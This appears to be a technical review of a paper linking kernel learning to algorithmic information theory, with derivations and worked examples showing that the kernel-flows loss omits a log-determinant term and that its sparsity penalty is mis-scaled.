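# Hamzi, Hutter and Owhadi on kernel learning and algorithmic information theory

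## The paper, and the ideas it joins

Kernel methods are machine-learning techniques that predict the output for a new input by scoring its similarity to inputs with known outputs. Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In *Bridging Algorithmic Information Theory and Machine Learning*, Hamzi, Hutter and Owhadi (2023) connect the two fields through the practical problem of choosing the similarity score, or kernel, from data. They argue that learning a kernel is a form of data compression, so the better kernel is the one that allows a shorter description of the data. On this view, sparse kernel flows, a method Hamzi, Owhadi and collaborators had already developed, follows from the length of such descriptions. It therefore no longer needs to be justified by cross-validation, the common practice of holding back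 part of the data and checking predictions against it.

Hamzi, Hutter and Owhadi posted the paper as a preprint on 21 November 2023 and revised it twice in April 2024. *Physica D: Nonlinear Phenomena* published it that year in volume 464, as article 134153. Boumediene Hamzi (Caltech and the Alan Turing Institute) and Houman Owhadi (Caltech) work on kernel methods for dynamical systems, where the task is to forecast a time series, often a chaotic one, from its past. Marcus Hutter (Google DeepMind and the Australian National University) works on universal induction, the theory of how an ideal learner would predict any sequence. The paper is the first of a series. *Bridging Algorithmic Information Theory and Machine Learning, Part II* (2025) extends the programme to unsupervised learning, and the reference list of *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) includes a part VII.

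### Kernels, and why the choice matters

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two inputs. It must also be positive definite: for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real weights c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. The Gaussian kernel is the usual example:

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ²)

The score equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls, and at distance σ the score is about 0.37.

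Suppose now that X lists N known inputs and y their outputs, with no noise. Write K(X, X) for the N × N matrix of scores between known inputs, and K(X, x) for the column of scores between the known inputs and a new input x. The prediction at x is

v(x) = yᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

The formula comes out of a short argument, which Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out in full. Every kernel has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, built from weighted sums of the form c₁K(x₁, ·) + … + cₙK(xₙ, ·). The squared size of such a sum, its squared RKHS norm, is cᵀK(X, X)c. For the sum to pass through the data, the weights must satisfy K(X, X)c = y, hence c = K(X, X)⁻¹y. Putting these weights back into the sum gives v, and putting them into the norm gives

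‖v‖² = yᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ y

Any other function in the space that passes through the same points equals v plus a remainder that is zero at those points. The remainder is orthogonal to v, so adding it increases the norm. This makes v the interpolant with the smallest norm, which for the usual kernels means the smoothest.

A small example that can be checked by hand shows the effect of the width. The output is 1 at inputs 0 and 2, and the predictions are at 1 (between the points) and 4 (beyond them). The last column gives the norm when the second output is changed to −1. The standard deviation comes from the probabilistic reading of the same formula, explained below.

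| Width σ | Prediction at 1 | Standard deviation at 1 | Prediction at 4 | Squared norm, outputs 1 and 1 | Squared norm, outputs 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.46 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 13.53 |

All four kernels reproduce the two known outputs exactly, so the known data give no reason to prefer one of them. But their predictions halfway between the two points range from almost 0 to slightly more than 1. *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (2026) describes the same pattern in general terms. Predictions return quickly to their default value and are under-confident when the width is too small, and they smooth over local detail and are over-confident when it is too large. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning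 for Astronomy* (2025) plots the effect for noisy data at length scales of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. At 0.5 the curve wiggles from one observation to the next, while at 5 it is very smooth and misses several of them.

The two norm columns are more relevant to Hamzi and colleagues' work. The wide kernel gives inputs 0 and 2 a similarity close to 1, so equal outputs at those inputs give a small norm and opposite outputs give a large one. With the narrow kernel, the two inputs count as unrelated, and the norm is 2 in both cases. The RKHS norm thus measures how well a set of outputs fits the similarities the kernel assigns to the inputs.

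The same formula also has a probabilistic interpretation. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariances K(x, x′). Conditioning a zero-mean process on the known outputs gives a process with mean v(x) and variance K(x, x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, x). (Hamzi and colleagues print K(x, x) as the mean, which looks like a slip; the standard result is v(x).) For a fixed kernel, the probability density of the outputs is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y). A small norm therefore means a high density, and the paper's link between kernels and code lengths starts from this relation.

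The variance formula does not contain y, so the standard deviations in the table would be the same if the second output were −1 or 1,000. Kanagawa and colleagues conclude that error bars from a kernel fixed in advance will generally be wrong, and that one has to adapt the kernel to the observed values, for instance by maximum likelihood or cross-validation.

In *Kernel Flows*, Owhadi and Yoo (2018) asked, "What is a good kernel?" They proposed that a kernel is good if its interpolant changes little when half of the data points are dropped. This criterion is an alternative to maximum likelihood and to hierarchical Bayesian inference, which places a prior on kernels. In *Learning dynamical systems from data*, Hamzi and Owhadi (2020) applied the idea to chaotic systems, including the Bernoulli map, which doubles a number and keeps the fractional part. With 200 training points and a Gaussian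 kernel of width 1, the root mean square error over 5,000 points was 0.182. With a kernel that mixed a Gaussian and a triangular part, the error was 0.019 after 100 steps of learning. Learning did not always help. On the logistic map, another standard chaotic system, learning a four-parameter kernel cut the error tenfold from one starting value but raised it fivefold from another.

Hamzi and Owhadi presented kernel flows as a variant of cross-validation, in a paper subtitled "a simple cross-validation perspective". In the later paper, Hamzi, Hutter and Owhadi aim to replace that justification but keep the algorithm, which still compares the full data with half of them.

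### Code lengths, complexity and description length

The other idea is that assigning data a high probability is equivalent to compressing them well. For any probability distribution P over a countable set of messages, there is a code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up, for message x. An outcome of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, add that if the messages follow P, no code that marks where each codeword ends has an average length below the average of −log₂ P(x), so this code is within a bit of the best. Real-valued outputs have a density instead of a probability, and rounding them all to the same fine precision adds about the same constant to every model's code length.

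This code length depends on a chosen distribution. Kolmogorov complexity dispenses with the choice and takes the length of the shortest program that outputs the object on a fixed universal computer. Hamzi and colleagues illustrate it with the string 10101010 and two programs that both explain it, "forever print(10)" and "forever print(10101010111111)". Both continue the string with a 1. They part ways at the tenth digit, where the short program prints 0 and the long one prints 1. Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory consistent with the data, favours the short program and its prediction. (The version of complexity in the paper counts programs whose output merely begins with the string, so they need not halt; Grünwald and Vitányi require the program to print the string and stop.)

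The example illustrates the idea but doesn't give an exact complexity, because complexity depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant hardly matters for long strings, but it outweighs everything else when the string has only eight digits. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the exact complexity of a single string means little.

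A more serious obstacle is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, another program could search through the integers and, for any given m, output the first one with complexity at least m. That second program has some fixed size c, and writing down m takes at most about 2 log₂ m bits, so the integer it outputs has complexity at most 2 log₂ m + c. But the integer's complexity is also at least m, and both bounds cannot hold once m is large. If c = 1,000, for example, they contradict each other from m = 1,020 onward. One can still compute upper bounds, since any compression program, such as gzip, supplies one.

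The minimum description length principle, MDL, turns these ideas into a rule for choosing between models. Here the paper's notation needs care. Its authors write K for a kernel and also for Kolmogorov complexity, and ρ for the kernel flows loss and also for a probability model, so that K(ρ) in the MDL rule has nothing to do with either the kernel or the loss. From here on K means a kernel, KC Kolmogorov complexity, ρ the kernel flows loss and Q a probability model. The rule, which the paper prints as the minimum of −log ρ(x) + K(ρ), then reads: choose the model Q that minimises

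−log Q(x) + KC(Q)

where x is now the whole body of data. The first term is the code length of the data under the model. The second is the length of a description of the model itself, without which nobody could decode the message.

Encoding 100 coin tosses with 80 heads takes 100 bits under a fair-coin model and 72.2 bits under a model with an 80 per cent chance of heads. The biased-coin model gives the shorter total description if describing the model itself takes less than 27.8 bits more than describing the fair-coin model. Plain maximum likelihood ignores the length of the model's description, so it always selects the model that fits best, however elaborate.

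Because KC is uncomputable, nobody can apply the rule in this ideal form. Practical MDL replaces the second term with the length of an explicit code for models. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives two simple examples. Naming one of nine candidates takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and the k-th candidate in an infinite numbered list can have a codeword of 2 log₂ k + 1 bits. These lengths don't depend on the sample size, but the code length of the data usually grows with it, so a complicated model can save enough bits on the data to offset its longer codeword only when the sample is large.

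Learning a kernel requires one adjustment, because the inputs are given and only the outputs need encoding. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) states the rule for this case as minimizing L(θ) − log Q_θ(y | x), where L(θ) is the length of the code for the parameters θ. It also notes that models with many parameters require rounding θ to some precision, and that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two terms. The same difficulty arises for a kernel with real-valued weights and widths.

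### What kind of argument the paper makes

The paper is a short theoretical note. It reports no experiments of its own and cites earlier studies of chaotic systems and climate data as evidence that kernel flows work. In the abstract, Hamzi and colleagues write that they "prove" that sparse kernel flows are the natural approach to learning kernels, but the paper contains no theorem to that effect. The numbered results are all in an appendix and are textbook facts, such as that every kernel has a function space and that one can write any kernel as an inner product of features. The central derivation takes up about half a page, and the authors introduce its key relation with the word "heuristically".

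Hamzi, Hutter and Owhadi hope to reformulate other machine-learning algorithms in terms of code lengths in later work. They also conjecture a link between the best number of data points and covering numbers, which count how many small balls it takes to cover a set. In a second appendix, they give an intuition for why the two fields should be connected. If two objects are similar, a short program turns one into the other, so similarity and compressibility go together. They leave the use of kernels to approximate Kolmogorov complexity to future work.

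Hamzi and colleagues argue for sparse kernel flows in two steps. They start with the kernel flows loss, which measures the relative change in the interpolant when half the data are removed. Using the Gaussian process, they interpret this loss as a ratio of log-likelihoods, and therefore of code lengths. They then build the kernel as a weighted sum of simple kernels and add a description-length penalty that grows with the number of non-zero weights.

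## How kernel flows score a kernel, and the likelihood reading

Kernel flows starts with a family of kernels that has adjustable parameters, such as a Gaussian kernel of unknown width, and improves the parameters in small steps. In the simplest version that Owhadi and Yoo gave, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of points at random from the training data.
2. Draw half of the batch at random.
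3. With the current kernel, interpolate the whole batch to get a function u, and interpolate the half to get a function v.
4. Compute the loss ρ, the squared relative difference between u and v in RKHS norm.
5. Move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers ρ fastest.
6. Return to step 1 with a fresh batch and a fresh half, until some stopping rule applies.

Write y_b and K_b for the outputs and the kernel matrix of the batch, and y_c and K_c for those of the half. The loss is then

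ρ = ‖u − v‖² / ‖u‖² = 1 − (y_cᵀ K_c⁻¹ y_c) / (y_bᵀ K_b⁻¹ y_b)

The second form holds because u also passes through the points of the half, which makes u − v orthogonal to v. Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖u‖² = ‖u − v‖² + ‖v‖²

and dividing by ‖u‖² gives the formula. It also shows that ρ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that the half already determines the interpolant of the whole batch.

For two points with similarity r, one of which is kept in the half-sample, the loss ρ is (1 − r)/2 if both outputs are 1 and (1 + r)/2 if they are 1 and −1. With a Gaussian kernel and inputs 0 and 2, increasing the kernel's width from 0.5 to 5 lowers ρ from 0.50 to 0.07 when the outputs are equal and raises it from 0.50 to 0.93 when they are opposite. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a wide kernel when nearby points have similar outputs and a narrow one when they don't.

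Step 5 needs a gradient, for which Owhadi and Yoo derived a closed formula. Let a be the vector of weights that build u out of kernel functions, and b the same for v, with zeros for the points outside the half. For a parameter θ,

∂ρ/∂θ = [bᵀ(∂K_b/∂θ)b − (1 − ρ) aᵀ(∂K_b/∂θ)a] / (y_bᵀ K_b⁻¹ y_b)

Each step therefore requires solving two linear systems of the size of the batch, however large the full data set is.

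### The original motive and the early results

The premise that halving the data should do little harm comes from numerical analysis, where the difference between a coarse and a fine solution is commonly used to estimate the error. Owhadi and Yoo also describe the method as a game in which one player chooses the outputs and the other sees half of them and guesses the rest. The second player's loss is ρ, and the algorithm changes the kernel to reduce this loss. *Learning "best" kernels from data in Gaussian process regression* (Akian, Bonnet and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as equivalent to "double, or nested cross-validation". Unlike ordinary cross-validation, the procedure measures the error in the norm of the kernel being tested.

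In Owhadi and Yoo's first experiment, the kernel came from a differential equation with an unknown conductivity. Given 128 observations of one solution, the algorithm approximately recovered the conductivity in 350 steps and made the interpolation more accurate. They then classified images with a more flexible version that learns a deformation of the input space. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, they ran 12,000 steps with batches of 600 images. The learned kernel then misclassified about 1.5 per cent of the test images when it interpolated only ten training images, one per digit. When it interpolated all 60,000, however, the error was 1.44 per cent, compared with 1.28 per cent before learning. Owhadi and Yoo concluded that the algorithm had mostly transferred information from the data to the kernel. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, learning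 reduced the error with all the training images from 12.75 to 10 per cent.

These results are now of historical interest, as are those of Yoo and Owhadi (2020). In *Deep regularization and direct training of the inner layers of Neural Networks*, they added a related loss to the training of neural networks, replacing the RKHS norm with the squared error on the batch. The added loss reduced the error on MNIST to 0.305 per cent, compared with 0.395 per cent for the better of two settings of dropout, a standard method for reducing overfitting.

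A failure from 2018 matters more for the theory. When Owhadi and Yoo trained on 600 images of twos and fours with very large steps, the loss ρ fell but the test error rose towards 50 per cent, no better than guessing. They explained that a low ρ cannot guarantee good predictions. If w is any function that fits the training data exactly, the kernel w(x)w(x′) reproduces all the outputs from a single point and has ρ = 0, however badly w predicts other data.

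### From the loss to a likelihood

Hamzi and colleagues connect ρ to probability in a few lines. They start from the Gaussian density, proportional to exp(−½‖x‖²) with ‖x‖² = xᵀK⁻¹x, and turn it into a heuristic:

‖x‖² ~ −2 log p(x)

Applying this to both terms on the right of ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² gives

‖u − v‖² ~ −2 [log p(y_b) − log p(y_c)] = −2 log p(y_h | y_c)

where y_h stands for the outputs of the held-out half. The last step is the definition of conditional probability. Dividing by ‖u‖² ~ −2 log p(y_b) leads to their conclusion:

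ρ ~ log p(y_h | y_c) / log p(y_b)

The numerator is the code length needed to send the held-out half to someone who already has the other half, and the denominator is the code length needed to send the whole batch. On this reading, ρ is the fraction of the message used for the held-out half, and a good kernel makes that fraction small.

Hamzi and colleagues call the result "like log-likelihood ratio", but it differs from the usual log-likelihood ratio, which compares two models on the same data and equals log p₁ − log p₂, the logarithm of a quotient. The expression above is a quotient of two logarithms, both from one model.

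The derivation also uses the probability p(ξ = u) that a Gaussian process ξ equals a function u everywhere. This expression has no literal meaning in the usual case, where the RKHS is infinite-dimensional. As Kanagawa and colleagues point out, a random draw from the process then lies outside the RKHS with probability one, whereas u always lies inside it. The argument works only for the finite list of outputs, which is the form used in the formulas above.

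### The missing determinant

The more serious gap is in the heuristic itself. The exact code length of N outputs under a Gaussian process is

−log p(y) = ½ yᵀK⁻¹y + ½ log det K + ½ N log 2π

*Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a tutorial, gives the first two terms as the function to minimise when choosing a kernel by maximum likelihood. The third term can be left out because it is the same for every kernel. Hamzi and colleagues also leave out the second term, which changes with the kernel. The proportionality they start from is correct for a single fixed kernel, because the second term is then constant, but the purpose of ρ is to compare different kernels.

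With nothing left out, the code length of the held-out half is

−log p(y_h | y_c) = ½‖u − v‖² + ½ log det C + ½ N_h log 2π

where N_h is the number of held-out points and C is the covariance matrix of their outputs once the kept outputs are known. The determinant has a simple interpretation. *Asymptotic Bounds for Smoothness Parameter Estimates in Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2022) includes a lemma that log det K is the sum of the logarithms of the prediction variances when the points arrive one at a time. The term is small when the kernel makes confident predictions and large when it makes vague ones. The squared norm does the opposite, because it divides each error by the predicted variance, so that a vague prediction makes any error look small. A Gaussian code length balances the two.

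A two-point example, not taken from the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose both outputs have variance 1 and correlation r under the kernel, and the observed outputs are 1 and 0.8. If we keep only the first, the kernel predicts r for the second, with variance 1 − r².

| Correlation r | Predicted second output | Standard deviation | ρ | Code length of second output (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
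| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.29 |

Kernel flows chooses r = 0.8, where the prediction is exactly right and ρ is 0. The code length is shorter at r = 0.9. The prediction is off by 0.1 there, but the kernel also predicts a smaller spread, and the gain in confidence is worth more than the loss in accuracy. The code length reaches its minimum near r = 0.98, where ρ is 0.45, worse than for a kernel that treats the two points as unrelated. (The last value can be negative because the table leaves out the constant for rounding the outputs.)

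Multiplying the whole kernel by 100 at r = 0.8 leaves ρ at 0, since both squared norms shrink by the same factor. The code length rises from 0.41 to 2.71 nats, because the standard deviation of the prediction is now 6 instead of 0.6. So ρ cannot set the overall scale of a kernel, and the error bars of a Gaussian process depend on that scale. The scale has no effect on ρ because ρ divides by ‖u‖². Without that division, one could make ‖u − v‖² as small as one likes by scaling up the kernel, which the determinant prevents in a Gaussian code. The two criteria still disagree when the likelihood chooses the scale too, as the likelihood's preferred correlation for the two outputs only moves from 0.980 to 0.976.

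The quotient also depends on how finely the outputs are rounded. Before rounding, it is 0.22 at r = 0.8 and −0.25 at r = 0.98. Rounding to three decimals adds about 6.9 nats per output, and the quotient, which is then the held-out share of the code length, becomes 0.47 and 0.44. With ever finer rounding, this share tends to one half for every kernel, because half of the points are held out. The difference between two models' code lengths avoids this problem, because the added constants cancel.

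For any number of points, if the outputs are a random draw from the Gaussian process with kernel K, then ‖v‖² and ‖u − v‖² are independent sums of squared standard normal variables. The first has one term for each kept point, and the second has one for each held-out point. The two sums are equal on average, so the average of ρ is exactly one half. The true kernel therefore gets a mediocre score, and minimising ρ will generally select a different kernel.

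### How far kernel flows and maximum likelihood diverge

Three years before the paper with Hutter, Chen, Owhadi and Stuart (2020) directly compared the kernel flows loss with empirical Bayes in *Consistency of Empirical Bayes And Kernel Flow For Hierarchical Parameter Estimation*. In their setting, empirical Bayes is maximum likelihood with the determinant included. They described the two methods as having distinct aims, with empirical Bayes meant to find the most probable parameters of the distribution behind the data and kernel flows meant to find the parameters with the smallest estimated approximation error.

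The main theorem of Chen and colleagues concerns random functions on a d-dimensional torus, a box whose opposite sides are joined. A parameter s sets the smoothness of the functions, which are observed on a regular grid. As the grid gets finer, the empirical Bayes estimate converges to s, while the kernel flows estimate converges to (s − d/2)/2. In one dimension with s = 2.5, the limits are 2.5 and 1, and a simulation with 512 observations gave values very close to both. A linear formula recovers s from the kernel flows estimate, as they note, but the kernel that this method selects is much rougher than the one that generated the data.

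The proof also shows the size of the missing term, the log-determinant. For a kernel of smoothness t below s − d/2, the squared norm stays bounded as data accumulate, while the log-determinant falls without limit, roughly in proportion to N log N. The log-determinant dominates the likelihood for every t below s. The norm grows fast enough to outweigh it only when t exceeds s, which is why the minimum settles at s. Kernel flows finds its optimum through a different trade-off. A larger t gives smoother basis functions, which approximate the function better, but it also measures the remaining error in a stricter norm.

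The kernel flows limit has a justification of its own. Chen and colleagues found that t = 1 in their example is the smallest value at which the mean squared error falls at the fastest possible rate as data accumulate. The value 2.5 gives the smallest error on average over random functions. Which of the two criteria does better depends on whether the model is right:

- When the model was correct, empirical Bayes was far more precise. Over 50 simulated functions, the variance of its estimate relative to the squared limit was 0.0000144, against 0.0036 for kernel flows, a factor of 250.
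- When they fitted a model with the wrong smoothness in order to locate a jump in a material's conductivity, kernel flows found the true position, 0.5. Empirical Bayes returned 0.3, the edge of the permitted range.
- Neither method could recover the length scale from a single function. Kernel flows very often ended at the upper limit of the permitted range for the inverse length scale, and the empirical Bayes estimates showed no pattern.

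Leaving out the determinant also has a practical benefit. Kernel flows can process a large data set in small random batches, and Chen and colleagues considered it unclear whether this would work for a loss with a log-determinant. Approximation theory and computation give good reasons to use ρ, but these reasons do not make ρ a code length.

### Whether cross-validation is unnecessary

Hamzi and colleagues conclude that cross-validation "is not a prerequisite" for establishing that kernel flows work, and they regard description length as the firmer foundation. This treats cross-validation and description length as competing justifications, but Fong and Holmes (2019) proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the two are closely related. Their result concerns the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a Bayesian model assigns to all the data together. For a Gaussian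 process with a fixed kernel, the marginal likelihood is p(y), and its negative logarithm is the code length.

Leave-p-out cross-validation holds out p of n data points and scores each by the log probability that the model gives it after seeing the other n − p. It then averages these scores over the held-out points and over every possible choice of them. Fong and Holmes showed that adding up these averages for p = 1, 2, …, n gives exactly the log marginal likelihood. This is because the model can predict the data one point at a time, each given the points before it, and the log probabilities add up to the log marginal likelihood in any order. Averaging over all orders produces the cross-validation scores.

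The two-point example confirms this. At r = 0.8, encoding one output given the other takes 0.50 nats on average, and encoding an output without the other takes an average of 1.33 nats, which add up to the pair's code length of 1.83 nats.

If the sum stops at p = n/2, it is even closer to kernel flows. Fong and Holmes proved that this partial sum equals the average of log p(held-out half | other half) over all ways of halving the data. This is the numerator of Hamzi and colleagues' ratio, with the determinant included. With the determinant, the code length of the held-out half is a cross-validation score, so an argument from code lengths cannot make cross-validation unnecessary. Dropping the determinant gives the original kernel flows loss, which still rests on the halving argument and the experiments.

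Ordinary cross-validation for Gaussian processes also includes the term. The version in *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* divides each squared error by the predicted variance and adds the logarithm of that variance. *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* relates these variances to the determinant in the likelihood. In this respect, maximum likelihood and standard cross-validation are more similar to each other than either is to kernel flows.

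Hamzi and colleagues make a stronger point when they write that one can use code lengths without assuming that the data are a sample from a true distribution, since a code length is a property of the data and the chosen model. But this advantage is not specific to algorithmic information theory. Fong and Holmes also interpret the marginal likelihood without assuming that any model is true, treating it as a running score for predictions.

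Their work also offers an argument for halving that Hamzi and colleagues do not use. The full code length includes predictions made from almost no data, which depend heavily on the prior. In a regression with 100 points where the truth was a straight line, a very vague prior on the slope gave the line a lower log marginal likelihood (−160.8) than a constant (−158.8). When at least half of the data was always kept for training, the line scored higher than the constant under every prior they tried.

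Restoring the determinant would still not exclude the kernel w(x)w(x′) that Owhadi and Yoo warned about. Adding a small noise variance makes its matrix invertible, but the code length of the training data then falls without limit as the noise shrinks. Cross-validation within the same data also fails to exclude it, because w already contains the held-out outputs. A criterion must include the length of w's description to penalize such a kernel.

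## The description-length penalty and sparse kernel flows

Hamzi and colleagues supply the missing description length by adding a penalty for each adjustable parameter. A weight or a width is a real number, so writing it out exactly would take infinitely many digits, but the data justify only a few.

### What a parameter costs

N data points typically determine a parameter only to within about 1/√N. Further digits would lengthen the message without noticeably shortening the part that encodes the data. Stating a parameter to this accuracy takes a code of length log √N = ½ log N, plus a constant that does not depend on N.

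For example, when the coin lands heads 80 times in 100 tosses, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.04. To one decimal place, the chance of heads has 11 possible values, so specifying it takes 3.5 bits. For a frequency near 0.8, the rounding adds at most about 1.3 bits to the code for the data. A second decimal place would take another 3.2 bits, more than it could save. With one decimal place, the whole description takes 75.7 bits, compared with 100 for the fair coin. The ½ log N rule gives 3.3 bits for the parameter. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives an exact formula for the parameter's share in a code that needs no rounding. That share is 3.7 bits here and stays within a constant of ½ log N as N grows.

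For a model with d parameters, the MDL rule then becomes: minimise

−log Q_θ(x) + (d/2) log N + O(d)

The last term depends on how sharply the probabilities change with the parameters but not on N, and Hamzi and colleagues suggest that one may be able to neglect it. They also derive the formula from Bayesian model selection, where it is called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The first term grows in proportion to N and the second only logarithmically, so once N is large enough, a useful extra parameter lowers the first term by more than it raises the second.

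The formula assumes independent observations and a smooth model, and kernel parameters do not always behave as it requires. Chen and colleagues showed that the amplitude of a Gaussian process can be estimated from the average of the squares of N normal variables, so the error shrinks like 1/√N. But in up to three dimensions, observing a single function does not determine the length scale, however dense the observations are. A penalty of ½ log N for the length scale would then count digits that the data never determine.

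### MDL and ordinary regularisation

The usual defence against overfitting in machine learning is to minimise a loss plus λR(f), where R(f) measures the complexity of the predictor f and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hamzi and colleagues compare this with MDL. Regularisation works with any loss, but someone has to choose R and tune λ, often by cross-validation. MDL prescribes the penalty, but the loss must be the log-loss, −log Q(x), because only that is a code length. They add that MDL makes no assumption about independence, whereas regularisation is somewhat tailored to independent data. (The formula with ½ log N does need such assumptions; the general rule with Kolmogorov complexity does not.)

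MDL leaves more freedom than this comparison suggests. In the modern version that Grünwald and Roos describe, the user picks a "luckiness function", which gives some parameter values shorter descriptions than others. The resulting estimator is a form of penalised maximum likelihood. Treating all values alike gives an infinite penalty even for a normal distribution with unknown mean.

Sparse kernel flows belongs with regularisation by the paper's own comparison, because its loss, ρ, is not a log-loss and its penalty strength, λ, must be tuned.

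### From a sum of kernels to sparse kernel flows

Hamzi and colleagues start from m simple kernels k₁, …, k_m, which may have inner parameters β such as widths, and combine them:

K(x, x′) = θ₁²k₁(x, x′; β) + … + θ_m²k_m(x, x′; β)

Squaring the weights keeps them from being negative, so the sum is again a kernel. The criterion is to minimise

ρ + (p/2) log N

over the weights and inner parameters, where p is the number of non-zero weights. Finding the exact minimum means solving a separate problem for each choice of which weights to keep. There are 2^m such choices, about 2.1 million for m = 21. Hamzi and colleagues therefore replace the count with the sum of absolute values:

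ρ + λ(|θ₁| + … + |θ_m|)

This is the objective of sparse kernel flows. Hamzi, Hutter and Owhadi call the new penalty a surrogate, by analogy with the common practice of replacing an awkward loss with a more convenient one. It adds an amount proportional to the size of each weight, whereas the count adds the same amount for every non-zero weight.

The count covers only the weights. It ignores the kernels' inner parameters, although these are also real numbers fitted to the data, so a periodic kernel with three of them adds the same penalty as a Gaussian with one. The count does not exclude Owhadi and Yoo's kernel w(x)w(x′) either. If someone built w from the data and added the kernel to the list, it would reach ρ = 0 with a single weight. The penalty can prevent this only if the list of kernels is fixed before anyone sees the data.

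### A penalty too large for the loss

The criterion as printed has a problem of scale, which a short calculation not in the paper shows. Since ρ lies between 0 and 1, adding kernels can lower it by at most 1. Each added kernel raises the penalty by ½ log N, which is 1.04 nats at N = 8 and 2.30 at N = 100. From N = 8 on, the penalty for a second kernel always exceeds the reduction in ρ, so minimizing the criterion always selects the single kernel with the lowest ρ. More data make the problem worse, because the penalty grows with N while the largest possible reduction stays at 1.

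This happens because ρ is a fraction, while the penalty is measured in nats. Replacing ρ with the full Gaussian code length, which grows with N, fixes the mismatch.

Suppose N outputs come in pairs, each output has variance 1, and the correlation is 0.5 within a pair and zero between pairs. One base kernel equals 1 for an input with itself and 0 otherwise. The other equals 1 for any two inputs in the same pair, including an input with itself, and 0 otherwise. The true kernel is an equal mixture of the two, and it shortens the code by an average of 0.144 nats per pair compared with the first kernel alone.

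| Outputs N | Price of the second weight (nats) | Average saving in code length (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 7.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 71.92 |

The evidence for the second kernel is slightly too weak with 20 outputs and more than sufficient with 100, which is how MDL is supposed to balance fit against complexity. If the half-sample keeps one output from each pair, ρ in a large sample is 0.50 for the first kernel alone and 0.46 for the best mixture. This improvement of 0.04 is the same for 1,000 outputs as for a million, and it is always smaller than the penalty for adding the second kernel.

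### Shrinking the weights

Replacing the count with absolute values removes this problem but creates another. The loss ρ does not depend on a kernel's overall scale, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without changing ρ. For any λ, the infimum of the objective is therefore the infimum of ρ, and the penalty does not influence which kernels to keep.

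In the example with pairs, with λ = 0.1 and the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the objective is 0.600 for the first kernel alone and 0.601 for the best mixture, so the simpler kernel narrowly wins. After dividing all the weights by 100, the values are 0.501 and 0.465, and the mixture wins easily.

Holding the overall scale fixed would make the penalty favour few kernels again. The weights enter the kernel as squares, so the penalty is λ times the sum of the square roots of the kernels' shares. This gives λ for a single kernel with a share of 1, and 3.16λ for ten kernels with shares of 0.1 each.

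A fixed noise term also works, and the implementation uses one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), who introduced sparse kernel flows in part V of the series *Learning Dynamical Systems from Data*, add 0.05 to the diagonal of every kernel matrix. If the weights then shrink towards zero, the noise term dominates the matrix, the inputs count as unrelated, and ρ moves towards about one half, which penalises small weights. Yang and colleagues present the noise term as protection against noisy measurements and non-invertible matrices, and they do not describe any normalisation of the weights. The printed formulas in the paper with Hutter omit the noise term.

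Hamzi and colleagues also describe the surrogate as having "the advantage of being convex". The penalty is convex, but the objective is not, so its local minima are not guaranteed to be global. Over positive weights, a convex function that stays the same when all weights are multiplied by a common factor must be constant. Without noise, ρ has this invariance, so it can be convex in the weights only if it doesn't depend on them.

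Lengyel, Hamzi and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Sum of Squares for Data Adapted Kernel Learning of Dynamical Systems*, state that ρ is generally not convex, and their experiments show that this matters in practice. They fitted a mixture of four kernels with ten parameters to three chaotic systems, allowing 200 evaluations of ρ per run. They compared gradient descent, starting with every parameter at 1, with a global search that evaluated ρ at 200 random settings and fitted a smooth surrogate to the results. Over ten runs, the global search reached a lower median ρ than gradient descent on all three systems: 0.0019 against 0.0092 on the logistic map, 0.0061 against 0.0079 on the Hénon map, and 0.030 against 0.066 on the Lorenz system. On a new Lorenz trajectory, forecasts with the globally chosen kernel took a median of 332 steps to reach an error of 25 per cent, compared with about 62 steps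 for gradient descent. The kernels with lower ρ also forecast better, which supports using ρ as a guide to forecasting. They found that random sampling alone accounted for much of the global search's benefit.

### How the implementation sets the penalty

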